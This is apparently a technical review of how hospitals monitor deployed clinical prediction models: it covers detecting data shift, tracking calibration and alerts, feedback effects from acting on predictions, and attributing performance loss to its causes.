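| Share of patients with a bleed | "Bleed" results: relative gain in accuracy | "Bleed" results: false alarms | "No bleed" results: relative gain in accuracy | "No bleed" results: false alarms |
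|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

A false alarm here is a flag on a correct result. The flags look worthwhile for "bleed" results, especially where bleeds are rare and many of the product's positive results are wrong. For "no bleed" results in a low-risk clinic, the trouble they cause outweighs their benefit. The gains depend on a radiologist correcting every flagged error, which the study did not test.

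*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the same work, adds that performance differed by gender, age and race. A hospital would also need scans with known diagnoses to train the five models for each new task.

So far this is a check on single scans. Fang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also track agreement over days or months and treat a drop as a sign of shift, but they did not test this. Tracking could detect some changes. Agreement was higher for larger bleeds, so it should fall if a hospital begins to see smaller ones, and the product would probably make more mistakes too. But tracking would miss a new scanner that caused all six models to make the same errors, because agreement would stay high.

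### What the Toronto detector found and missed

The Toronto study is a broader test of label-free detection because it covers several kinds of real change. Subasri and colleagues used the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at five academic and two community hospitals from January 2010 to August 2020. Every 24 hours, an LSTM model used laboratory results, transfusions, imaging reports and administrative data to estimate each patient's probability of dying in hospital within two weeks.

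To choose a detector, the researchers created artificial shifts by adding random noise to the data or swapping features. They compared several ways of condensing the inputs and several statistical tests, including Kolmogorov–Smirnov and chi-squared. The best detector applied MMD to the outputs of a model trained on the reference data. They then used it on differences they expected to cause trouble.

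| Difference | Alarm? |
|---|---|
| Men or women only | No |
| Age groups under 65 | Yes, with a larger shift in younger groups |
| Arrival from a nursing home or another acute hospital | Yes |
| Model from community hospitals, used in academic ones | Yes |
| Model from academic hospitals, used in community ones | No |
| Changed numbers of BNP and D-dimer tests at one hospital | Yes |
| New high-sensitivity troponin test at two hospitals | No |
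| COVID-19, whole period | No |
| COVID-19, 14-day windows | Yes, in April 2020 |

BNP is a marker of heart strain, D-dimer of blood clots and troponin of damage to heart muscle.

The detector found a shift between the two types of hospital in only one direction, even though swapping the groups does not change MMD. This is probably because the detector uses predicted risks, which came from a different model each time. It detected the shift in the direction where performance fell more. In the 2023 version of the study, which used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and fewer patients, AUROC fell by 4.0% when a community model moved to academic hospitals and by 1.1% in the opposite direction.

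The detector raised no alarm when the two hospitals changed troponin tests in February 2015, and this result is harder to interpret. The 2023 version lists ordinary and high-sensitivity troponin as separate inputs, so after the change one should have had more missing values and the other fewer. A monitor on individual inputs would probably have raised an alarm. The study's detector compared only predicted risks, which may have changed little if the model gave troponin little weight. The lack of an alarm would then be reasonable, but the study doesn't establish that the predictions stayed accurate.

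The choice of time window can determine whether a shift is detected. A comparison of the whole COVID-19 pandemic period with earlier years showed no shift, but the rolling window detected one in April 2020, during Ontario's first wave and lockdown. The quieter months most likely diluted the change in the longer comparison, since a one-month disturbance makes up only a sixth of a six-month average.

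The laboratory alarms coincided with losses of accuracy in some groups of patients. AUROC fell by 0.12 for respiratory disease. It fell by 0.26 for nervous system diseases after the change in BNP testing, and by 0.11 for cancers after the change in D-dimer testing. The standard deviations reported with these figures understate the uncertainty, because they come from retraining the model five times with different random starting values and leave out the uncertainty due to small numbers of patients. The paper also contradicts itself on the dates, putting the BNP change in 2015 and the D-dimer change in 2018 in one sentence and reversing them in the next.

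### Updating the Toronto model after an alarm

The researchers also simulated using the detector to decide when to update the model. They replayed March 2019 to August 2020 day by day, with a 14-day window. They never updated one version of the model, updated others on a schedule, at intervals of 7 to 60 days, and updated the rest only after an alarm. Updating after alarms worked better than updating on a schedule.

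The best settings were a threshold of p below 0.01 and 1,000 patients per test. Training on all recent patients worked better than training only on patients whose outcomes the model had predicted correctly or who it had predicted would die. Too many training passes made the model fit the newest patients so closely that it lost what it had learned from earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

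The two time settings are unclear. According to the 2025 paper, the best results came from updating every 120 days with data from the previous 60 days, to allow for delays in getting outcomes. But updates on a 120-day schedule would not be triggered by alarms. The 2023 version separates the amount of past data in each update from how old that data can be, and finds that a lag of up to 60 days does little harm. The researchers may therefore have meant 120 days of data ending 60 days before the update.

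The printed gain in AUROC over the locked model during the pandemic is 0.44, which is almost certainly wrong. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so even if the updated model were perfect, the locked one would have scored at most 0.56, close to chance. If the updated model scored 0.87, the locked one would have scored 0.43, worse than chance. Yet the same paper reports AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 across major diagnosis groups for a model trained on 2010–2018 data and tested on 2019–2020 data. The 2023 version also lists COVID-19 among the diagnoses for which the model did particularly well. Training on data from several hospitals, the study's other remedy, raised AUROC by only 0.04 to 0.05.

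A misplaced decimal point would explain the number, but that is a guess. Anyone citing it should first check it against the supplement and the paper's plot of AUROC changes over time, which marks the average for each period. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, but the researchers appear to have chosen the best settings on the same 18 months in which they measured the gain, which would overstate the gain a hospital should expect.

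### Whether measured shift predicts worse performance

Label-free detection would be more useful if a larger measured shift reliably meant a larger loss of accuracy. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) looked for this link in MIMIC-IV, a public database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The study divided 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019 into 12 yearly batches. The inputs were patients' characteristics and broad groups of diagnosis and procedure codes.

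The researchers measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between every pair of years and sorted the years into two groups with similar data. Then they trained models on each year to predict death in hospital, tested every model on all 12 years, and sorted the years again by how the models performed. In one typical comparison, the data split into 2008–2014 and 2015–2019, and sorting by the models' sensitivity moved only 2014 to the later group. Of 24 statistical tests of whether the two groupings matched, 23 gave a p-value below 0.05.

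Both splits fall around the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes. Models did best when their training and test years were on the same side of the switch, even though the researchers had merged the old and new codes into common groups. The share of patients who died was stable, so label shift was not the cause.

The p-values overstate the evidence because the test treats the 12 years as independent, and neighbouring years resemble each other. If two unrelated series each changed once, at a random point in the 12 years, the changes would fall within a year of each other about a quarter of the time. The coding change makes coincidence unlikely here, but the study then amounts to one large event that affected both the data and the models, so it doesn't show that a shift half as large would do half the damage. The analysis also used all 12 years at once, so it didn't test whether a team in 2014 could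 have predicted the trouble.

A further weakness is that MIMIC-IV disguises admission dates to protect patients, so the assigned year can be off by one in either direction. The researchers repeated the analysis with three-year groups and reached the same main conclusions.

### Harmless alarms and silent failures

An alarm means that recent patients differ from the reference patients, which does not necessarily mean that the model has become less accurate. In the 2023 version of the Toronto study, the detector raised an alarm for patients aged 45 to 64, but AUROC did not fall in that group. The study called every statistically significant difference a "harmful" shift, which assumes that the difference does harm. After an alarm, a team can quickly check which inputs changed and how many more or fewer patients now have a predicted risk above the decision threshold. If that number has barely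 changed, the alarm is less urgent but still needs investigation.

The opposite error, a missed shift, is worse, and no better test can remove it. A pure concept shift leaves P(x) unchanged, so any statistic that software calculates from recent patients' inputs keeps the same distribution. A detector testing at the 0.05 level therefore has a 5% chance of raising an alarm whether mortality has halved, doubled or stayed the same. This limit applies to every method in this section, because a locked model's predicted risks, a support vector machine's flags and the agreement among five other models all depend only on x.

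The hypothetical drug that cut deaths from 200 to 120 per 1,000 patients could go undetected in this way. If patients start it after the model makes its prediction, their records at the time of prediction look the same as last year's patients' records. Comparing the two sets of records can't show that the predictions are now too high.

In practice, concept shifts often come with other changes in the data. COVID-19, for example, also changed who was in hospital. A team is more likely to detect a shift if it also monitors data that the model does not use, such as dispensing records and virus tests. The team can use these data to detect a change, but it needs to know which patients died to measure how far off the predictions are.

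## Measuring performance when outcomes arrive

To learn how far off a model's predictions are, a team has to store each one, wait for the patient's outcome and compare the two. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in use at a large healthcare organisation and recorded how long this wait lasted. Transfers to intensive care took one to three days to appear in the records, sepsis diagnoses took 3 to 14 days, and confirmed diagnoses from specialist clinics took two to eight weeks.

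The team should group patients by the date of the prediction and analyse a group only when its follow-up is complete. If the outcome is death within 30 days, a death on day 3 can enter the records at once, but nobody can count a patient as a survivor until day 30. A team that counts results as they come in will therefore overestimate the death rate among its most recent patients.

### A monthly set of measures

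Calibration, discrimination and alerts can each go wrong separately, so the team needs figures for all of them:

- For calibration, it calculates the ratio of observed to predicted outcomes and the calibration slope.
- For discrimination, it calculates the AUROC.
- For alerts, it counts how many staff receive per 100 patients, and calculates PPV and sensitivity at the threshold in use.

A calibration plot shows where on the risk scale the errors lie. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* puts the same number of patients in each bin, so that no point depends on only a few patients.

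Overall figures can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model predicts 100 deaths in a month and 100 patients die, so the ratio of observed to predicted deaths is 1. Among patients under 75, the model predicted 60 deaths and 45 occurred. Among older patients, it predicted 40 and 55 occurred. The ratios are 0.75 and 1.38, so the model overestimated risk for the younger group and underestimated it for the older group.

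Sensitivity needs particular care because it depends on patients the model did not flag. If only patients with a positive result get a biopsy, missed cancers may never enter the records, and sensitivity will look too high. This problem is called verification bias. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) trace the concept to research on diagnostic tests in the 1980s.

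### Calibration usually fails first

In an early demonstration from 2017, summarised by Van Calster and colleagues, Davis and colleagues built models of hospital-acquired kidney injury using 2003 data from US Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on patients admitted up to 2012. The AUROC stayed near 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk. This happened with every algorithm they tried, from logistic regression to neural networks.

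The incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over those years. If the average prediction had stayed at 7.7%, the models would have predicted 24% more injuries than occurred. Patients also became older, and more of them had diabetes or cancer, which may have raised the predictions and widened the gap.

Davis and colleagues tested their models on past records, whereas Kopanitsa's four systems were in live use, with parameters and thresholds unchanged for the 18 to 24 months of the study.

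| System | AUROC at validation | First six months | Later | Calibration slope at validation | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Risk estimated from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

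In the first three systems, the AUROC had barely changed after six months, but the calibration slope had already dropped by about 0.1. By contrast, the scan-based system lost the most discrimination and the least calibration, so a team that tracked only calibration would have underestimated its decline. All four systems belonged to one organisation, which limits how far the pattern generalises.

Calibration can fail in the same way when a model moves to another hospital. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) describes a model that identifies thyroid cancers likely to resist radioactive iodine. At a second centre, its AUROC was close to 0.90, but only 61 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted, and the calibration slope was 0.30.

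### How long it takes to detect a change

In an invented example, a model gives every patient a 10% risk of dying within 30 days, and the true risk then falls to 7%. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a single two-sided test at the 0.05 level, the team needs

n = [1.96 · √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 · √(0.07 × 0.93)]² ÷ (0.10 − 0.07)² ≈ 715 patients

If the model scores 20 patients a day, 715 patients take 36 days to arrive, and the last of them needs 30 days of follow-up. The team gets its answer about 66 days after the change, when 1,320 patients have already received an outdated prediction. This delay depends heavily on the size of the change.

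| New true risk | Patients needed | Days for them to arrive | Days until the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 238 | 12 | 42 |
| 7% | 715 | 36 | 66 |
| 9% | 6,860 | 343 | 373 |

Changes within a subgroup take even longer to detect. If the fall from 10% to 7% affects only a tenth of patients, two of them arrive each day, and the team needs 388 days to detect the fall.

Subasri and colleagues consider it impractical to wait for measured deterioration before updating a model, because outcomes arrive too late. In this example, though, more than half of the 66 days is spent waiting for enough patients. Recording outcomes faster would therefore remove only part of the delay. Pooling data from several hospitals could shorten the rest if the same change affected all of them.

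### Control charts

That calculation assumes a single test, but a monitoring team tests its data repeatedly. Testing accumulating data five times at even intervals, each time at the 0.05 level, raises the overall chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

A control chart is a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks. It plots a running statistic against a control limit and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses the limit. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues use versions of the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart. To check that PPV stays at or above a chosen value c, the basic version calculates

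C(t) = max over τ of Σ (c − yᵢ), summed over flagged patients from τ to t

where yᵢ is 1 if flagged patient i had the outcome and 0 if not. Nobody knows when a change began, so the chart tries every possible starting point τ and keeps the largest sum. This stops a long good period from masking a recent decline.

For example, the invented hospital whose PPV fell from 25% to 18% during an epidemic could set c at 0.25. Each false alert would then add 0.25 to the sum, and each correct alert would subtract 0.75. These balance out at a PPV of 25%, but at 18% the sum rises by an average of 0.07 per alert. After 1,000 alerts it would have risen by about 70, while chance alone typically moves it by about 14. The team sets the control limit to keep the chance of any false alarm during the monitoring period at a chosen level. In Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues' simulations, that level was 10% over 4,000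 patients.

One study compared three kinds of chart on a simulated model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. The first tracked overall predictive values, and the second tracked them within subgroups. Which of these detected the change faster depended on how many patients it affected and whether they belonged to a subgroup chosen in advance. The third checked for overconfident predictions, meaning predicted risks further from 50% than the true risks, and was consistently the most likely to detect the change.

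However, the simulated change was a rise in risk. A model that predicts 10% when the true risk is 7% is not overconfident by this definition, because 7% is further from 50% than 10% is. The third chart would therefore miss the hypothetical fall in mortality and most of the overestimation that Davis and colleagues found. A team that uses this chart should add another for predictions that are too high.

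### When staff act on the prediction

All these measures compare a prediction with the patient's outcome, but the prediction may influence that outcome through a feedback effect.

In a hypothetical hospital, a model gives 100 patients a 40% risk of death, and staff receive an alert for any risk above 30%. Without treatment, 40 would die. Staff treat all 100, which halves their risk, and 20 die. The model now seems to predict twice the true risk, and the share of flagged patients who die has dropped from 40% to 20%, although the model correctly predicted what would happen without treatment.

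Suppose the team recalibrates these predictions to 20%. The patients fall below the alert threshold, staff stop treating them, and deaths return to 40. The same would happen to any patient whose untreated risk is between 30% and 60%, because treatment halves that risk to below the 30% threshold. At the next review the model seems to predict too few deaths, so the team raises the predictions, the alerts return and the cycle starts again. A new drug that patients get regardless of the alert would not cause this cycle, because its benefit would continue after recalibration.

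Feedback can also make a wrong prediction look right. If doctors give only palliative care to a patient who a model wrongly predicts will die, the patient may die for lack of treatment, and the prediction will look correct in the records. Ibrahim Habli of the University of York warned against judging a technology by its accuracy alone, in comments published by the Science Media Centre on a study of how accurate predictions can lead to worse outcomes.

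Feedback may explain part of Kopanitsa's results. When treatment helps the patients with the highest predicted risks, fewer of them have the outcome than predicted, and the calibration slope falls below 1. The slope fell furthest in the two systems that sent staff alerts or lists of patients to review. Those systems also had the largest increases in missing inputs, so the study cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of missing inputs. It found no clear link between calibration and how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts, but staff can acknowledge an alert without treating the patient.

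### What retraining does to the model

In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019), Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argue that the better a model and its treatments work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They add that refitting may not be the best response. Later researchers tested the idea by altering outcomes in real hospital records.

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) used data from 130,000 patients at Mount Sinai and Beth Israel Deaconess. In one simulation, a model predicted death after admission to intensive care, and staff prevented 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted. The researchers changed those patients' outcomes to survival and retrained the model on the altered records. With sensitivity held at 90%, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining, and AUROC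 fell from 0.82 to 0.74. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the invented hospital.

The loss is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths, and a second assumption may explain much of it. The simulation also assumed that staff would neglect 1% of the patients correctly predicted to survive, and that these patients would die. Among 1,000 patients with 10% mortality, at the sensitivity and specificity above, prevention would avert about 4.5 deaths and neglect would cause about 4. Because the neglected patients looked healthy, catching 90% of deaths requires lowering the threshold to flag more healthy-looking patients, which reduces specificity.

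Acting on one model's predictions can also make another model less accurate. In a second simulation, staff prevented some later deaths by acting on a kidney injury model's predictions, and the researchers then trained a mortality model on the altered records. The mortality model's specificity was 0.58 instead of 0.63 when staff prevented 5% of the predicted injuries, and 0.54 when they prevented half. In a third simulation, two models ran together, and acting on one model's prediction changed the patient enough to invalidate the other's. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that, in the version published in a journal, specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining and by 8% to 15% in the second simulation, and that in the third each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

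Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated self-fulfilling predictions using 31,269 intensive-care stays from Beth Israel Deaconess. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the doctor trusted it, they changed the patient's recorded outcome to death. With repeated updates, the false positive rate (the share of survivors whom the model flags) rose from an initial 20% while the AUROC stayed stable. A model trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated did better than one updated every year on the altered records, although the updated model did better when predictions did not affect the records.

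Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis because doctors in the main version believed every prediction. The rise was slower when doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. Both studies are good evidence that feedback can spoil retraining data. Neither study measured how many outcomes a real model changes, so their percentages are not forecasts for a hospital.

### Finding the risk without an alert

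To tell a failing model from a successful one, a team needs to know what would have happened to flagged patients without the alert. The main methods for estimating this differ in the assumptions behind them and in what they require of patients.

| Remedy | What it assumes | Ethical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record each alert and the treatment that followed | Staff record their actions and the timing accurately | Extra work for staff, but no patient loses an alert |
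| Withhold some alerts at random | Staff do not learn the score in another way | Some patients may miss a treatment that would have helped |
| Compare with sites that have no alert | Patients, care and records are otherwise similar | Patients at those sites go without the alert |
| Adjust for treatment with causal methods | The records contain every reason for treatment that also affects risk, and some patients at each level of risk go untreated | No patient loses an alert, but a hidden bias could keep a harmful model in use |

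The first step is to record when staff act on a prediction, because causal adjustment depends on that record. Vaid and colleagues point out that without it, every patient with a positive prediction may become unsuitable for retraining. But the record alone does not show what a treated patient's risk would have been without treatment. When they gave the model an extra input showing that staff had acted on a prediction, the model relied too heavily on that input and performed worse on later patients. Excluding patients from the training data if staff had acted on their predictions did not fully restore performance either.

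Adam and colleagues had more success when they updated the model without any of the patients it had flagged. This worked almost as well as removing only the false outcomes, which a real hospital could not identify. But it also improved the AUROC when there was no feedback, so the gain does not come only from repairing the damage done by feedback.

Withholding alerts at random gives the most direct answer. If N patients qualify for an alert and patient i has a known probability pᵢ of having it withheld, the estimated risk without an alert is

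(1 ÷ N) · Σ yᵢ ÷ pᵢ, summed over the patients whose alerts the hospital withheld

If each of 1,000 flagged patients has a 10% chance of having their alert withheld, about 100 will go without one. If 40 of them die, the estimated death rate without alerts is (40 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 1,000, or 40%. The hospital can withhold fewer alerts from the patients at highest risk, but each of those patients who goes without an alert then gets more weight, which makes the estimate less certain.

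Withholding alerts can do serious harm. In the invented hospital, estimating the untreated risk to within about 10 percentage points requires withholding alerts for 92 patients. If staff would treat none of them unprompted, about 18 would die who would have lived with treatment. That is indefensible when the treatment is known to halve mortality. Withholding alerts is easier to justify when nobody knows whether they help, or when the treatment is minor, such as the follow-up appointment in Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues' readmission example. Adam and colleagues also raise the practical objection that doctors may stop trusting a model that handles two similar patients differently.

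Randomising treatment can either speed up or slow down detection. In the readmission simulations, it helped when the change affected patients who got a follow-up appointment, who were the minority in ordinary practice. When the change affected patients who didn't get one, randomising slowed detection because it left fewer of them to observe. A chart that ignored treatment was erratic. It was the fastest when risk changed for everyone, but partly because PPV had already dropped when staff began to act on the model.

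Using another hospital as the comparison avoids randomising individual patients, but it reintroduces the differences between hospitals that affect models. A health system can reduce this problem by switching on the alert at one hospital after another in random order. The hospitals still waiting serve as the comparison, and all of them eventually get the alert.

Causal adjustment uses the patients whom staff chose not to treat. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) show when a team can monitor a model using only these patients. The team must compare outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk, since untreated patients mostly have low predictions. It must also assume either that the treatment decision is unrelated to the patient's risk without treatment, once the recorded data are taken into account, or that the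 bias from any remaining link between the two stays the same over time.

The second assumption is weaker, but it can still be enough to detect a change. Suppose doctors skip treatment for flagged patients who look well, and 30% of those patients die, while the risk across the whole flagged group is 40%. The 30% underestimates the group's risk, but if doctors keep choosing whom to treat in the same way, a later drop to 20% would still indicate a real change. If doctors start to trust the model more and leave only the healthiest patients untreated, the same drop could occur with no change in risk.

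When staff trust a model more, they also leave fewer flagged patients untreated, which makes the risk without treatment harder to estimate. If staff treat 90 of 100 flagged patients and four of the other ten die, the estimated risk of death without treatment is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues tested their monitoring method on a locked model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic. A continually retrained version of the model stayed well calibrated.

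### Monitoring at the Mayo Clinic

Collecting outcomes at all can be hard, as the Mayo Clinic found. Its Control Tower model, introduced in 2018, predicts which inpatients at two hospitals in Rochester, Minnesota, need palliative care. The palliative care team reviews the scores. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, by Faust, Wilson and colleagues, describes two years of monitoring the model.

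The data scientists planned to check predictions against whether patients received palliative care. They never built the separate data pipeline this required, as other work piled up. Instead, they monitored the model's predicted risks and its 126 inputs, comparing values from the last two weeks with those in the training data. They could therefore detect a broken input but not a pure concept shift.

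Four people shared the routine, each taking a month at a time and checking a web page every Monday and Thursday, usually for only 5 to 10 minutes. The checks uncovered a gradual fall in troponin results, which the team traced to a new laboratory code that was not linked to the model's existing input. Linking it fixed the problem. Most other faults were technical, such as overnight database updates that ran late and left the morning's scores out of date.

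The team also agreed on four messages for clinicians. Blue meant the model was working normally, and green meant its layout had changed slightly. Yellow meant staff should use their discretion, for example because scores were a day old. Red meant they should not use the model until the team had repaired it, for example because an input was missing entirely.

Faust and colleagues describe the predicted risks as mostly stable, with the average rising by 0.005% a day. If this is a relative increase, the average rose by about 4% over two years, which is small. If it means percentage points, the average rose by 3.65 points, which is large for a model whose scores are mostly near zero. Either way, we cannot tell from the trend whether more patients needed palliative care or the model had drifted.

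As with visible sepsis alerts, a high score can prompt the palliative care visit that makes it look correct, so outcome data alone would not have settled the matter. But from 2019 to 2022 the hospital was also testing the model in a randomised trial that introduced it to one group after another. Outcomes from groups that did not yet have the model could have shown how well it predicted palliative care that its scores had not prompted.

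## Finding the cause and choosing a response

When a model's predictions stop matching outcomes, the right response depends on the cause, and different causes can look alike. If a model predicts twice as many deaths as occur, a new drug may be working, staff may be acting on the alerts, or a broken laboratory connection may be feeding the model old results. A team can save work by first ruling out a data fault, then finding when the change began, identifying the patients and inputs it affects, looking for a clinical event that fits, and finally estimating how much of the decline in performance each cause explains.

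### Data faults and dates

A data fault is usually quick to check for, and overlooking one spoils every later step. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a model that predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will cancel. In one test, the customers really were less active. In another, a simulated database fault set the recorded activity of half the customers to zero while their behaviour stayed the same. The researchers then estimated the model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, in two ways without using new outcomes. One method assumed the customers had changed, and the other assumed only the records had.

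| What really changed | Error if the method assumes changed customers | Error if it assumes changed records | Error if nobody adjusts the old score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Records | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Each method was accurate only when its assumption was true. When both the customers and the records had changed, keeping the old score unchanged worked better than either method. A hospital would make the same kind of error if it mistook a failed laboratory connection for a change in its patients, although these data are not clinical.

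To look for a fault, the team can take about 50 recent patients, compare each value the model received with the value in the source system, and rerun the model on the correct values. With images, the fault may be in the file. In *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026) exported one eye scan in three file formats and ran a model that outlines the layers of the eye on each file. The pixels differed only subtly, but the model outlined the layers correctly in only one file.

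If the data are sound, the team dates the change. A CUSUM chart helps, because the starting point that produced the largest sum estimates when the change began. The shape of the change narrows the possible causes. An overnight jump suggests new software or a new test, while a gradual change suggests ageing patients or growing use of a drug. Newly recorded values give the clearest date, as with LDH at Clalit.

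### The affected patients and inputs

A small overall loss can hide a large one in some patients. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, developed a method called SHIFT to find such patients. It starts by splitting the change in a model's average error into two parts:

change in error = [avg_new Z_old(x) − avg_old Z_old(x)] + avg_new [Z_new(x) − Z_old(x)]

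Z_old(x) and Z_new(x) are the average errors for patients with inputs x in the old and new settings, and the averages run over the old or new patients. The part in the first brackets comes from covariate shift and the rest from concept shift. SHIFT tests whether either part has done serious damage in any subgroup above a minimum size. The team decides in advance on that size and the smallest loss worth knowing about. SHIFT then tests whether a change in one or a few inputs could explain the damage.

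Singh and colleagues tested this method on a model that predicts unplanned readmission. They trained the model on 7,468 patients from an academic hospital and applied it to 6,515 from a safety-net hospital, which treats many people with little or no insurance. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new patients. The number of earlier emergency visits stood out as an explanation for both covariate and concept shift. When one input stands out for both, it can mean that the input's definition has changed. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted the number of visits differently. After they corrected the difference, covariate shift no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup. The cause was therefore a data fault, which comparing 50 records within one hospital could have missed.

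SHIFT can miss real damage. In simulations with 8,000 records from each setting, it detected concept shift in a subgroup 56% of the time and covariate shift 94% of the time. Two older tests detected the concept shift only 26% and 6% of the time. SHIFT also lists an input as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out, so it can list many inputs when the dataset is small.

Different methods can also attribute a loss of accuracy to different inputs. SHIFT and a forerunner, *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), both examined models that predict health-insurance coverage and lose accuracy between Nebraska and Louisiana. The earlier method identified annual income as the source, while SHIFT identified demographic factors. Differences in the models and samples may explain some of the disagreement, but a team should treat such results as possible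 explanations to check.

The team can now use Finlayson and colleagues' checklist and its own register of treatment changes to look for a clinical event that fits the date, the patients and the inputs. A matching date alone doesn't establish the cause. The developers of *dashi* used it on the text of 2.6 million emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain and traced an abrupt change at the end of 2014 to new protocols and a new storage system. They also saw a change in March 2020, when Spain's COVID-19 lockdown began, but wrote that they had not yet found its source. Callers, diseases and call handling could all have changed that month.

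A stronger check is to test what else would be true if the event were the cause. If a new drug is the reason a model predicts more deaths than occur, the excess should be largest on the wards that adopted the drug first and absent in patients who cannot take it.

### Each cause's share of the loss

Several things often change together, and the team needs to know which to fix first. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide the loss among the causes in four steps:

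1. Experts draw a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. For example, arrows might run from age to vital signs, and from both to death. This splits the data into mechanisms: P(age), P(vital signs | age) and P(death | age, vital signs).
2. The team lists every combination of mechanisms that could have changed while the others stayed as they were.
3. Software estimates the model's performance under each combination by reweighting the old patients. For each mechanism that changes, a patient's weight is multiplied by

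   w = [P(new | v, c) ÷ P(old | v, c)] × [P(old | c) ÷ P(new | c)]

   where v is the variable, c its direct causes, and P(new | …) the probability that a patient with those values comes from the new setting. Classifiers trained to tell old patients from new ones supply these probabilities.
4. The software introduces the changes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the loss that each mechanism adds. This average is the mechanism's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for sharing a total fairly among contributors.

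In an invented example, a model's Brier score rises by 0.06 at a new hospital. The Brier score is the average squared gap between predicted risk and outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Changing only the age mix would raise it by 0.01, and changing only the risk at each age would raise it by 0.03. The age mix therefore adds 0.01 if it changes first and 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03 if it changes last. The average of these two figures is 0.02, so the age mix accounts for a third of the loss and the changed risk for two-thirds.

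Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts death in intensive care, trained in the Midwestern United States and used in the South. Earlier work had found that such models lost little accuracy between regions, so the researchers removed some older patients from the training data to create a larger shift. The method attributed 0.0108 of the 0.0366 rise in Brier score, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older patients back to the training data cut the loss by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the 250 available Southern patients, alone or combined with the Midwestern ones. The test shows that the method can find a cause the researchers had introduced, but not whether it estimated the other causes' shares correctly, because the true shares are unknown.

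The method needs outcomes from both settings, and it rests on three assumptions:

- The diagram is correct and every variable in it is on record. If frailty is missing, its effect will appear as a change in the risk of death.
- The mechanisms change independently of each other.
- Every kind of new patient also exists among the old ones. The first COVID-19 patients broke this assumption.

The diagram matters because data alone generally cannot show the direction of cause and effect. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the same loss of performance is due entirely to a change in the inputs if the inputs cause the outcome, and entirely to a change in the outcome if the outcome causes the inputs.

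*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to software that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. When different experts drew the reference outlines, the method attributed a 7.4% change in performance to the outlines and 1.6% to the images. When the imaging centre changed, it attributed 6.5% to the images and 2.6% to the outlines. The pattern is plausible, but the data came from only 53 patients, and the standard deviation of each estimate is larger than the estimate.

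### Comparing the responses

The table gives rough times for a hospital that has the necessary staff and data.

| Response | Time to take effect | Data needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the input | Hours to weeks | Proof of the fault, such as paired old and new measurements | "Correcting" a real change in patients |
| Change the threshold | Hours | Recent alerts and some outcomes | More missed cases or false alerts |
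| Limit use to some patients or sites | Hours | Results by subgroup | Excluded patients lose any benefit |
| Suspend the model | Minutes | Evidence of harm, or serious doubt | Losing correct alerts |
| Recalibrate | Days to weeks | The new prevalence, or about 1,000 to 2,000 recent outcomes | Wrong risks if the ranking has changed |
| Retrain | Weeks to months | Often thousands of recent outcomes | Unstable predictions and loss of earlier abilities |
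| Replace the model | Months or longer | Enough to develop and test a new one | New, unknown faults |

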